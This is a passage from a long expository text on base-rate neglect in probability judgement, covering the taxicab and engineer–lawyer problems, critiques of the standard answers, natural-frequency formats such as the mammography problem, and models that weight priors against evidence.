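The two mistakes give the same answer in the cab problem because the witness is equally good at recognising both colours. They give different answers when the error rates are unequal. In Arbital's medical example, where the correct answer is 43%, the inverse fallacy gives 90%. Ignoring the base rate gives 75%, because a positive result is three times as likely in the sick as in the healthy. The distinction matters to anyone collecting numbers for a model, because someone who ignores the base rate may still give a sound likelihood when asked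 for one, whereas someone who confuses the two conditional probabilities may give the wrong one.

Bar-Hillel tested for base-rate neglect with a problem that had no witness, so people could not answer by repeating a witness's accuracy. The problem said that 80% of people aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and that a study had found that "the percentage of suicides is three times larger among single people". It asked how many of 100 suicides in this age group were by single people. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 80 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so the correct answer is about 43. Of the 37 people who answered, 43% said 75, which would be correct if the two groups were the same size. Only six gave an answer between 30 and 50.

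The number 75 doesn't appear in the problem, so people can't have copied it. They must have turned "three times" into three-quarters and left out the 80% and 20%. This suggests base-rate neglect without the inverse fallacy, which makes it less likely that the inverse fallacy accounts for all such errors. Some doubt remains because "the percentage of suicides" could mean each group's share of all suicides, in which case 75 would be correct.

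Don Lyon and Paul Slovic asked people to choose among reasoned arguments that only the base rate mattered in the cab problem, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, although the argument for both set out the correct reasoning. Bar-Hillel also describes an experiment in which the problem left out the base rate and nobody seemed to notice. She concluded that people ignore base rates because they believe them to be irrelevant. This fits either explanation of the 80%, since someone who thinks the witness's accuracy is already the answer will see no use for the base rate.

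### Whether probability theory requires 41%

An answer of 80% is an error only if the textbook answer is the right standard, and several philosophers and psychologists have denied that it is. Some object to putting any probability on a single event. For a frequentist, who defines probability as how often something happens in a long series, one particular cab was either Green or it wasn't. Gigerenzer quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". On this view, people who answer 80% haven't broken any rule of probability, because the rules don't apply to single events.

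That would make 80% as meaningless as 41%, so it hardly supports the common answer. It also doesn't apply to the suicide problem, which asks for a number out of 100. And a frequentist could accept a version of the engineer and lawyer question: among all the men in the collection whose descriptions resemble Jack's, what proportion are engineers? The factor of 5.44 applies to that proportion too.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a different objection, which Gigerenzer summarises. Cohen thought that some probabilities of single events need not be additive. In standard probability theory, the chances of "Green" and "not Green" must add up to 1, so if one is low, the other must be high. In what Cohen called Baconian probability, both can be low when there is little evidence either way. He also assumed that people are competent reasoners. If they are, then when most people give an answer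 that the experimenter counts as wrong, that is a reason to doubt the experimenter's standard.

Gigerenzer agrees that not every use of "probability" has to be additive, but he rejects the assumption that everyone reasons competently in all situations. In the 1973 study, half of the participants judged the probability that each man was an engineer, and half judged the probability that he was a lawyer. For each description, the two groups' medians added up to about 100%, which suggests that these participants used "probability" in the standard, additive way.

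### Which cabs to count

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, accepted that base rates can matter but questioned when people must use them. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a comment on a review by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler, he distinguished between requiring people to equate their probability with a base rate and merely permitting it. The cab problem illustrates the difference. If someone picks a cab at random from the whole city, anyone who knows only that 15% of the cabs are Green should put the chance of Green at 15%. But the cab in the problem was in a hit-and-run accident at night, and we are not told that 15% of such cabs are Green.

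The *reference-class problem* is that one case belongs to many populations. The cab is one of all the cabs in the city, but also one of the cabs on the road at that hour, the cabs in that district and the cabs that have accidents. Each class may have a different share of Green cabs. A narrower class usually fits the case better but has fewer records. Suppose the police know of only eight hit-and-run accidents involving cabs, two of them Green. Using 25% as the base rate instead of 15% would raise the answer from 41% to 57%, but eight accidents are far too few to tell the two rates apart.

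Levi also allowed for indeterminate probabilities, meaning that someone may be entitled to a range instead of a single number. If Green cabs could make up anything from 5% to 50% of the cabs in such accidents, the chance that the witness is right lies between 17% and 80%, so 41% isn't the only defensible answer.

But this doesn't justify 80% either. That figure is at the top of the range, and it is correct only if Green and Blue cabs have equally many accidents of this kind. As there are 85 Blue cabs for every 15 Green ones, the average Green cab would have to be in nearly six times as many of these accidents as the average Blue one. Someone who knows nothing about the accident rates still knows that most cabs are Blue, so their ignorance doesn't justify treating the two colours as equally probable. Uncertainty about the reference class is a reason to look for a better base rate or to give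 a less definite answer.

### What the witness knew

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum questioned the other half of the calculation, the witness's accuracy. His 1983 analysis used signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present. A cab seen at night gives the witness an impression of colour that may be more or less green, and he says "Green" if the impression passes some threshold. If he raises the threshold, he mistakes fewer Blue cabs for Green ones but misses more Green ones. The witness's two error rates therefore depend on both his threshold and his eyesight.

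*Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* describes a version of the cab problem in which the court tests the witness on 100 Blue and 100 Green cabs. It points out that on the night of the accident, he may have known that Green cabs were rare and so been more reluctant to say "Green" than in the test. His error rates in the test would then be the wrong ones to use.

The effect could be large. Suppose the impressions from each colour follow bell curves of the same width, and the witness scores 80% on both colours in the test. If he sets his threshold to make as few mistakes as possible in a city with 15% Green cabs, he will call 43% of Green cabs green but only 3% of Blue ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 to about 14, and the chance that the cab was Green rises from 41% to 71%, which is much closer to the common answer of 80%.

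But people are told how accurate the witness is, and nothing about a shifting threshold. To defend the common answer, we also have to assume that the witness uses the base rate very well, although most people who read about him don't seem to use it at all. Bar-Hillel describes variations that provide a better test, including some in which the witness says that the cab belonged to the larger company. With a base rate of 85% and an accuracy of 80%, he would then be right 96% of the time if his threshold stays fixed and 91% if it shifts. People's most common answer still matched his accuracy, so it was too low on either assumption.

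An online experiment in *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* shows which results depend on the threshold. People judged the probability that a cab was Blue for several witnesses and several base rates, each given as the percentage of night-time accidents in the previous two years that had involved Blue cabs. These accidents were a more suitable reference class than all cabs in the city. The table compares some of the average answers for a witness who was right 80% of the time in the test with the correct answers on each assumption. The figures for a shifting threshold come from the same bell-curve calculation as before.

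| Blue cabs' share of accidents | Witness says | Average answer | Correct if threshold is fixed | Correct if threshold shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | "Blue" | 53% | 41% | 71% |
| 85% | "Green" | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| 85% | "Blue" | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| 15% | "Green" | 32% | 4% | 9% |

In the first two rows, the witness contradicts the base rate. People thought a Blue cab slightly more probable in the first row than in the second. This order is wrong if the witness's threshold is fixed, and the chapter takes it as a possible sign that people give the base rate too little weight. But the order is right if the threshold shifts, so these answers can't establish neglect unless we know how the witness behaves.

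In the last two rows, where the witness and the base rate agree, people were much too cautious on either assumption. Edwards described this conservatism, which is the opposite of the overconfidence that the original cab problem seems to reveal.

### Whether people believed in the random draw

The engineer and lawyer study has no witness, and its instructions fix the reference class as a particular set of 100 people. Gigerenzer objected instead to how the descriptions were supposed to have been chosen. The proportions of 30 and 70 are relevant only if the descriptions are a random sample, but the experimenters had made them up. The instructions said "at random", but he doubted that this was enough. People may be used to guessing occupations from television shows in which a panel questions a guest. Producers pick the guests deliberately, so a panel that started from national employment figures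 would do badly.

He raised the same objection to a well-known medical problem, in which a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. When asked for the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, almost half of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School answered 95%. The textbook answer is 2%. But people usually visit a doctor because they have symptoms. If those symptoms had already raised the chance of illness to 50%, 95% would be correct for a test that detects nearly every case. The question told people to assume that they knew nothing about the patient's symptoms, but it didn't say that the patient was a random member of the population.

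The objection is weaker against the engineer and lawyer study, because the instructions did specify random selection. The story was untrue, but the right answer depends only on what participants had been told. Participants also used the base rate when they had no description, although that question included a reminder that the man was chosen at random, unlike the questions about Jack and Dick.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that people came much closer to Bayes' rule when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. This suggests that many people in the original study hadn't noticed or hadn't believed that the descriptions were drawn at random. That helps explain why they neglected the base rate, but someone who reads that a sample is random and disregards that fact has still misused the information.

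The promised bonus may also have affected the answers. Experts who could reliably tell engineers from lawyers would hardly need the base rate, so people trying to match them might reasonably have given it less weight than their own ability justified. But the bonus can't explain the answers about Dick, because no expert could have learned his occupation from that description.

### Which findings survive

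The objections most weaken the claim that each problem has a single correct answer. A critic can defend 80% in the cab problem by choosing a different reference class or assuming a different threshold for the witness, and can defend 95% in the medical problem by assuming that the patient has symptoms. The problems as worded in these experiments don't give enough information to make 41% or 2% the only correct answer.

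People's answers are harder to justify when they are compared across versions of a problem. Some assumptions make 80% the right answer for one base rate, but it is difficult to find any that keep it right when the base rate changes and when the witness names the other colour. The cab problem is therefore good evidence that many people don't respond to the base rate, even if it is poor evidence of how far each answer is from the correct one.

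The engineer and lawyer study withstands criticism best, because its instructions state the population and the method of selection, and because the factor of 5.44 doesn't depend on how anyone interprets Jack's hobbies. It shows that people who read such instructions give too little weight to the base rate when they judge informative descriptions. They ignore the base rate when a description is worthless only if they have already judged other descriptions.

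The Tom W. experiment is more open to objection because nobody told the participants how his description had been selected. The experiment with the five schoolboys is safer because Kahneman and Tversky told the participants that the boys had been randomly selected from those who had gone on to graduate school. The participants' rankings still had almost no relationship to the size of the fields. The suicide problem avoids the objections about single events and witnesses, but its ambiguous wording makes it weaker evidence than the engineer and lawyer study.

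## What makes people use base rates more or less

The people who guessed Jack's occupation gave the base rate a little weight, which is typical. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) reviewed the published experiments and concluded that people almost always use base rates. How much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how it presents the information. Base rates have more influence when people have learned them implicitly or can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case.

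A base rate can "almost always" have some influence and still have far too little. Koehler counted even the engineer and lawyer study as evidence that people don't routinely ignore the base rate, although the base rate changed the odds there by a factor of only 1.22, when it should have changed them by 5.44. The conditions he lists matter more than the label, because someone who needs probabilities from other people may be able to arrange some of those conditions.

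### Base rates that look like causes

Bar-Hillel thought people rank information by how relevant it seems. The more relevant item dominates, and people combine two items only if both seem equally relevant. Information seems more relevant if it concerns the particular case or looks like a cause of the outcome. The psychologist Icek Ajzen similarly proposed a "causality heuristic", by which people disregard information that is "valid but noncausal". In the suicide problem, for example, people use the higher suicide rate among single people because it suggests a cause, and disregard the fact that most young adults are married, which doesn't seem to cause anything.

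Bar-Hillel tested her account by rewriting the cab problem so that the base rate seemed to describe the suspect. A pumping station has two motors of the same model and age, but motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that identifies the faulty motor four times out of five points to B. The numbers are the same as in the cab problem, so the chance that B is at fault is again 41%. The median answer from 39 people was 40%, compared with 80% in the cab problem.

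She also tried the opposite change, making the evidence look less relevant. In this version, 85% of the city's cabs are still Blue, but the victim heard an intercom and did not see the cab's colour. The police find intercoms in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. The median answer from 35 people was 48%.

These medians are close to 41%, but they don't show that people applied Bayes' rule, because Bar-Hillel ran seven problems of these two kinds with the same numbers and got medians from 38% to 75%. The most common answer overall was still 80%, which 44 of 220 people gave. Another of her problems suggests that when people do combine information, they average it. Two witnesses said the cab was Green, one of them 80% accurate and the other 70%. Of 29 people, 24 answered 75%, halfway between the two. Independent witnesses who agree should be more convincing together than either is alone,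 so the answer should be 90% if the base rate is ignored and 62% if it is included. People who average in this way would put motor B at about 48%, which is near the right answer only because of the numbers in the problem.

The motor problem changed the reference class as well as the appearance of a cause. Its base rate is a share of breakdowns, which is the right reference class for a question about a breakdown, whereas the cab problem gives a share of all cabs and asks about an accident. People may have given the motor's base rate more weight because it was more relevant. Tversky and Kahneman's causal version of the cab problem has the same ambiguity. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) describes its base rate as referring to drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents instead of cabs in general. The intercom problem avoids this objection because it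 keeps the original base rate.

People may also neglect the base rate when another number looks causal. Bar-Hillel told people that 80% of adults report dreaming (Dreamers) and 20% do not (Nondreamers), and that in close to 70% of married couples both partners belong to the same group. She then asked for the probability that the husband of Mrs X, a Nondreamer, is also a Nondreamer. The most common answer was 70%, as if people chose partners like themselves. But if people married without regard to dreaming, both partners would be Dreamers in 64% of couples and Nondreamers in 4%, for a total of 68%. The matching figure is therefore what chance alone would produce, and the correct answer is the base rate, 20%. When Bar-Hillel stated that mating was random in this respect, the median answer fell only to 50%.

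### Watching the draw

In the motor problem, the base rate seems to apply to each motor. A base rate can also seem relevant because people see that the case came from the population it describes. This probably explains why, in the 1988 experiment by Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, people who drew the descriptions of engineers and lawyers from an urn came closer to Bayes' rule than people who only read about the draw, even though both groups knew the same proportions.

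Kopp's experiment suggests that people pay attention to the base rate even when the urn is imaginary. He collected the data in the same year for a thesis supervised by Gigerenzer and Hell, and published them in 2025. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, solved written problems about urns and cabs, with base rates between 10% and 20%. In the basic urn problem, they read that someone had picked an urn from a set of mostly green urns and drawn one blue ball from it. They then estimated the probability that it was one of the rarer blue urns, which contained mostly blue balls. Their answers averaged 38.1%, compared with a correct average of 37.8%.

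With three blue balls, the correct average rose to 87.8%, but people's answers averaged 36.3%. They had hardly responded to the additional evidence, so their accuracy with one ball was probably a coincidence rather than good reasoning. In the cab problems, people responded more to the evidence and neglected the base rate. Kopp concluded that the setting shifts people's attention between the base rate and the evidence. If so, a procedure that makes people use the base rate more can also make them use the evidence less, and their answers may not improve.

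### Learning a base rate from experience

Early experiments on this subject let participants observe more than later ones did. In a typical experiment by Edwards and his colleagues, one bag held 70 red poker chips and 30 blue ones, and another held the reverse. A coin toss decided which bag to use. Participants saw 12 chips, one at a time, and after each one revised their estimate of how likely each bag was. They then learned which bag had been used and started again with different bags. Kahneman and Tversky condensed this procedure into a written description followed by one question.

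Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, measured how general this change was. In a review of 604 experiments, they compared 163 from the earlier tradition with 30 that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973. Participants received feedback in 56% of the earlier experiments and none of Kahneman and Tversky's. Experimenters used physical objects such as chips or dice in 66% of the earlier experiments and 3% of Kahneman and Tversky's. The median number of answers per person fell from 77.5 to 3. Lejarraga and Hertwig suggest that these differences help explain why Edwards found that people relied too much on their prior probabilities, while Kahneman and Tversky found that people relied on them too little.

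The evidence for this is indirect, because the two traditions differed in many other ways, including how much evidence they gave people. The bag experiment also could not reveal base-rate neglect, only conservatism, because the coin toss made both bags equally probable at the start. A participant who ignored the base rate would still have started from even odds and reached the same answer.

Koehler's review supports the role of learning more directly. Lejarraga and Hertwig quote his finding that base rates have more impact, both in and outside the laboratory, when people have "directly experienced" them by seeing the outcome of one case after another. He speculated that people remember such base rates better or learn them through a separate, implicit system.

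Experience is less reliable for rare events. In studies of gambling choices, people tend to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight when they learn the odds by sampling, and too much when they read the odds. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. A doctor who has seen 50 patients has a 60% chance of never having encountered a condition that affects 1 person in 100.

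### The mammography problem

A written problem can imitate experience by giving the numbers as counts of cases. The standard example is the mammography problem, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) adapted from David Eddy's work in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In the usual version, a forty-year-old woman who attends routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. Her mammogram is positive. What is the probability that she has cancer?

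Bayes' rule gives

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The second version describes 1,000 women. Ten of them have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. How many of the women who test positive have cancer? There are 8 + 95 = 103 positive results, and 8 of them come from women with cancer, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8% again. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* sets out the same counts in a table:

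| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

These are *natural frequencies*, counts from a single population in which every group keeps its real size. Counts from groups whose sizes were set by a researcher don't qualify. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 women who have cancer and 1,000 who don't, and gets 800 positive results in the first group and 96 in the second. Dividing 800 by the 896 positive results gives 89%, which is far too high for a woman who tests positive at a screening clinic, because making the groups equal removed the base rate from the counts.

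With natural frequencies, the counts of 8 and 95 already reflect the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people and remembers how many with a certain symptom had the disease and how many did not. She doesn't need to remember how common the disease is, so neglecting the base rate is "perfectly rational". This holds only while her patients come from the same population. If the disease is ten times as common in the next valley, a patient there with the symptom has a 48% chance of being ill, and she will underestimate that chance from her old counts unless she knows that the base rate has changed.

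The method is quick enough to use without paper. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning*, describes driving to an HIV test that he needed for an American green card. He knew that about 0.02% of German men had the virus, that the test detected 99% of infections and that it gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected men. He pictured 10,000 men, two of whom have the virus and will almost certainly test positive. About 50 of the others will also test positive, so his chance of infection after a positive result would be about 2 in 52, or 4%. He also wondered which population's base rate to use, because he belonged to several with different rates, and counting doesn't settle that.

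### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the two formats on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved 15 problems, on topics including mammography, cabs and suicides, and solved different versions of them a week later. To exclude lucky guesses, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method.

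Each problem also had a short version in both formats. The short mammography version gave the proportion of women who test positive (10.3%, or 103 in 1,000) and the proportion who have cancer and test positive (0.8%, or 8 in 1,000). The table shows the share of correct solutions.

| Information given | As probabilities | As counts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, sensitivity and false positives | 16% | 46% |
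| Short version | 28% | 50% |

In all 15 problems, the standard version with probabilities had the lowest success rate. In the students' notes, 99 of 433 solutions with probabilities gave the equivalent of the test's sensitivity, or a number within five points of it. This mistake, called the inverse fallacy, was less common when students got the same information as counts (55 of 445 solutions). Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later reported that physicians, too, reached the right answer 46% of the time when they had counts.

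Writing "1% of women" instead of "a probability of 1%" doesn't have this effect. In a second experiment, 15 students in Konstanz solved half of their problems with single-event probabilities and half with percentages of a group. Out of 1,080 answers, they reached 66 valid solutions with probabilities and 60 with percentages. Kopp also found that relative frequencies did not reduce the biases in his urn and cab problems. Percentages of a group have the same drawback as probabilities, because 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it are shares of two different totals.

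Later studies confirmed the benefit but found lower success rates. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, in which an average of 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The Salzburg students may have done better because they had as much time as they wanted, spent about two hours in total and worked on the same kind of problem repeatedly.

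The advantage also varies with how researchers present the problem. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier analysis of 90 comparisons from 30 papers, found a smaller advantage when both formats came with pictures and when both used the short version. In the Salzburg results, the advantage was likewise smaller with the short versions, at 22 percentage points compared with 30 for the standard ones.

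People's skill with numbers also matters. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave both formats to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those already good with numbers. In the newest synthesis, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) put typical success with natural frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the task. They also note that people can learn to solve these problems in either format and remember how, and that mathematically trained people can do well even with probabilities. Counts are therefore most useful to people who lack such training but are comfortable with numbers.

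Weber and colleagues found that many people who receive counts convert them back into probabilities before solving the problem, which makes the calculation harder. The researchers attribute this to habit, since German schools teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, and people often stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available. Some may also suspect that counting isn't proper mathematics.

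### Why counts help

The simplest explanation is that counts make the arithmetic easier. The standard probability version requires multiplying fractions, adding the products and then dividing, while the count version requires only one addition and one division of whole numbers. The short version removes the multiplications from the probability format, and this raised success from 16% to 28%, which supports the explanation.

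But easier arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. In the short version, both formats require a single division, 0.8 by 10.3 or 8 by 103, yet the success rate was 28% with percentages and 50% with counts. Trouble with the division probably doesn't explain the gap, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted answers left as fractions. More students evidently knew which two numbers to use when they saw them as counts. A 2026 study of clinicians, *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, likewise attributes most errors to how people picture the problem and fewer to the calculation.

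This fits the *nested sets* account set out in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*. On this view, counts help because they show which groups lie inside which. The 8 women with cancer and a positive result are visibly part of the 103 with a positive result, and the answer is their share of that group. If this is right, other ways of showing the groups should help too, even with probabilities. Fenwick and colleagues report that visual aids reliably help, but *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review of such aids, found mixed results.

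Giving people cards to move around also improved their answers in the experiments in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, with both counts and single-event probabilities. This is evidence against the idea that only frequencies help. Making the sets visible doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because it didn't come simply from having every group and subgroup represented in the pack.

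Gigerenzer and Hoffrage favoured an evolutionary explanation. They argued that the mind should work best with counts because humans and other animals learned from one case after another long before anyone used percentages. They compared the mind to a pocket calculator, which can multiply but produces nonsense if someone enters binary numbers. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review that supports this explanation, argues that it fits research on how animals search for food. The review also credits the approach with predicting several of the helpful formats, which its rivals explained only afterwards.

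Rewriting a problem in counts also simplifies the arithmetic and reveals the sets, so success with counts can't show that evolution is responsible. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer's *Ecological rationality or nested sets* describes one form of the evolutionary account, in which people process counts automatically, and contrasts it with the nested sets account, in which they analyze the problem deliberately. Automatic processing should need little working memory, which gives a way to test between the accounts. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, people with more working memory did better on problems with counts, and people did worse when they also had to do a demanding second task. This is evidence against automatic processing, though not against Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original claim that counts require less computation.

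### What an interviewer can arrange

Every condition that makes people use base rates more connects the individual case to a population. A motor's record of breakdowns seems to belong to that motor, drawing a description from an urn shows where it came from, and counts place the woman with a positive result among 103 others. Someone interviewing experts for probabilities can make some of these connections, but not all.

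Giving the information as counts is the easiest change to make, since it only requires different wording and perhaps a diagram or a pack of cards. The interviewer has to choose a population large enough to give whole numbers. Gigerenzer's HIV example uses 10,000 men, because with 1,000 the number infected would be 0.2. *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems* uses 10,000 women for the mammography problem, 100 of them with cancer. The interviewer can also give the base rate for the relevant population, such as cabs in accidents instead of cabs in the city, if anyone has recorded it.

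Describing a case as a random draw is suitable only if it was chosen at random, and a patient who came to the doctor because of a lump was not. An interviewer also can't make a base rate causal when it isn't, or give an expert years of experience in an afternoon. Showing the expert a long series of past cases with their outcomes might help, but an interviewer who has those records could calculate the base rate directly from them.

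Counts also can't correct a wrong belief about the base rate. An expert who thinks 50 in 1,000 women at screening have breast cancer, when the true number is 10, will expect 40 true positives and about 91 false ones. She will conclude that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 30% chance of cancer, instead of 8%.

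## Measuring how much weight people give to base rates and to evidence

Someone who answers 80% in the cab problem may have given the base rate too little weight, or the witness too much. To tell these errors apart, researchers take the logarithm of the odds form of Bayes' rule, which turns its multiplication into addition, and attach a weight to each term:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

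The correct weights are a = b = 1. If a is below 1, the person gives the base rate too little weight, and if a is 0, they ignore it. If b is below 1, they respond too little to the evidence, and if b is above 1, they respond too much. This form, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, summarises people's answers but doesn't describe the reasoning behind them.

The table shows the answers different weights would produce in the cab problem, where 85% of cabs are Blue and the witness is right 80% of the time.

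| Weights | Chance of Green if he says "Green" | Chance of Blue if he says "Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (correct) | 41% | 96% |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 63% | 90% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 26% | 92% |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 74% | 99% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 46% | 83% |

In the original problem, where the witness contradicts the base rate, neglecting the base rate and overreacting to the witness both push the answer up. A person with a = 1 and b = 2.25 would give the usual wrong answer of 80% without neglecting the base rate. When the witness agrees with the base rate, neglect makes the answer too low, while overreaction makes it too high. Estimating both weights therefore takes several questions with different base rates and evidence.

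A person who gives both the base rate and the witness half the weight they should get is nearly right when the two conflict, but much too cautious when they agree. The online cab experiment with several witnesses and base rates found roughly this pattern. If the witness's threshold is fixed, the experiment's averages imply a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 on the base rate and 0.3 to 0.5 on the witness.

The engineer and lawyer study lets us estimate only a, because the weighted likelihood ratio cancels when we compare the two groups. Their odds should therefore differ by a factor of 5.44 raised to the power a. The actual factor was 1.22, so a is roughly 0.12.

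### Estimates from the laboratory

Grether tested whether people would still judge by representativeness when the random process was transparent and some of them were paid for being right. His participants saw six draws from one of two sources and guessed which source the draws came from. Two-thirds of the items in source A were of one kind, compared with half of the items in source B. The prior probability of A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

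A sample in which four of the six items are of that kind looks exactly like A, but it is only 1.4 times as likely to come from A as from B. If A has a prior probability of 1/3, B is the better guess, with a probability of 59%. Grether found that people gave more weight to the sample than to the prior. Because they chose a source instead of stating a probability, his data show the relative size of the two weights better than their absolute size.

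The economist Daniel Benjamin pooled many experiments of this kind in a 2019 review. In experiments that presented all the evidence at once, people gave the prior an average weight of 0.60. They gave the evidence an average weight of only 0.20, estimated from problems with even prior odds. In experiments that paid people for accuracy, the averages were 0.43 for the prior and 0.38 for the evidence. When people revised their estimates after each new item, the averages were higher, at 0.88 for the prior and 0.53 for the evidence. Individual studies of these revisions ranged from 0.51 to 1.88 for the prior and from 0.25 to 1.23 for the evidence.

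People usually give too little weight to both base rates and evidence. Base-rate neglect and conservatism therefore don't contradict each other, since base-rate neglect means underweighting the base rate and conservatism means underweighting the evidence. Testing only whether people favour the evidence over the base rate can't show this, because a person who gives each a weight of 0.5, when the correct weight is 1, favours neither and still gets most problems wrong.

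In some later experiments, people also neglected the prior but overweighted the evidence instead of underweighting it. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated weights of 0.68 on the prior and 2.20 on the evidence. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people also overreacted to informative evidence, and did so more when it confirmed what they already believed. By contrast, *CogBench* (2024) describes an experiment that used a wheel of fortune for the prior and two urns for the evidence, in which people gave the prior and the evidence similar weights, both below 1.

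Another experiment shows base-rate neglect without estimating any weights. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports that people changed their probability estimates by about the same number of percentage points whatever their prior. The change should depend on the prior. Evidence that is right 80% of the time should move a person by 30 points from a prior of 50%, but by only 11 points on average from a prior of 90%, because there is less left to learn.

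The weight on the prior comes closest to 1 in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which put it between 0.94 and 0.98. Participants saw two, three or four decks of cards, each equally likely to be the one in use, and judged the chance that it was the green deck. They could therefore see a prior of 1/4 as one deck among four. This display resembles the counts that help people with the mammography problem, and the priors were also much less extreme than 15 to 85. The result is encouraging for anyone who can present a base rate this way, but it doesn't show that people would do as well with a percentage in a paragraph of text.

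### Why the bags of chips showed conservatism

Edwards gave a typical example of conservatism with his two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 30%, in which someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70% or 80%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by the same amount, so the surplus of four red chips gives

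(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30

and a probability of 97%. Someone who says 70% has answered as if a single red chip had been drawn, which is a weight of 0.25 on the evidence.

*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that someone who revises too little could be overweighting the prior or underweighting the evidence. In this example, the person must be underweighting the evidence, because the prior odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the weight on the prior has no effect.

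Edwards blamed a failure to combine items of evidence properly. Another possible explanation was that people misjudge how likely each sample is in the first place. In 1968, Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards tested this by asking 24 undergraduates to judge which of two populations various samples came from, and then to estimate how often each possible sample would occur. For samples of five or eight, the students spread their estimates too evenly, overestimating how often unusual samples would occur. When the researchers put these estimates into Bayes' rule, the results closely matched the students' earlier judgements. The students had apparently combined their numbers correctly but started from inaccurate likelihoods. A study of 17 people by Gloria Wheeler and Lee Roy Beach, also from 1968, found much the same.

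That can't be the whole explanation, because people also respond too little to a single chip. Benjamin's average weight for single observations is 0.70, or 0.86 in experiments that paid for accuracy, and people are unlikely to misjudge how often one draw from a 70% red bag will be red. In other experiments, people estimated likelihoods for items such as reconnaissance reports and then revised their opinions by less than their own estimates implied. This supports Edwards, although the participants may have doubted their estimates or thought that some reports repeated others. Both explanations are probably partly right, so his remedy of letting a computer combine the numbers can correct only part of the error.

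A low weight on the prior can also produce caution if people revise their opinion repeatedly. Each posterior becomes the next prior, so old evidence loses weight again at every step. Suppose a person with a = 0.6 and b = 1 hears an endless series of independent reports, each four times as likely if a hypothesis is true. The log odds never exceed

log 4 ÷ (1 − 0.6)

which corresponds to a probability of 97%. Someone using Bayes' rule would pass that figure after three reports, starting from even odds. Neglecting the prior makes people jump to conclusions after one surprising report, but keeps them from becoming certain after many consistent ones.

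People who give too little weight to a prior can become less confident in a hypothesis after seeing evidence that supports it. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992), people knew that hypothesis A had a prior probability of 90%. They then saw ten results, each of which had a 60% chance of favouring A if A was true and a 40% chance if it was false. When six of the ten favoured A, the correct answer was 95%, but the median answer was 70%. When the results were split five to five, they favoured neither hypothesis, so the correct answer was still 90%. The median answer was 60%, which implies a weight on the prior of only 0.18.

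James Troutman and James Shanteau (1977) found a smaller effect of the same kind with beads from two boxes. After seeing two beads, people put the probability of one box at 69.9% on average. The experimenter then drew a sample containing no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty sample came first, people stayed at 50%, so they evidently knew it gave no information about the box. Just being asked to revise an opinion seems to weaken the prior.

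### Strength and weight

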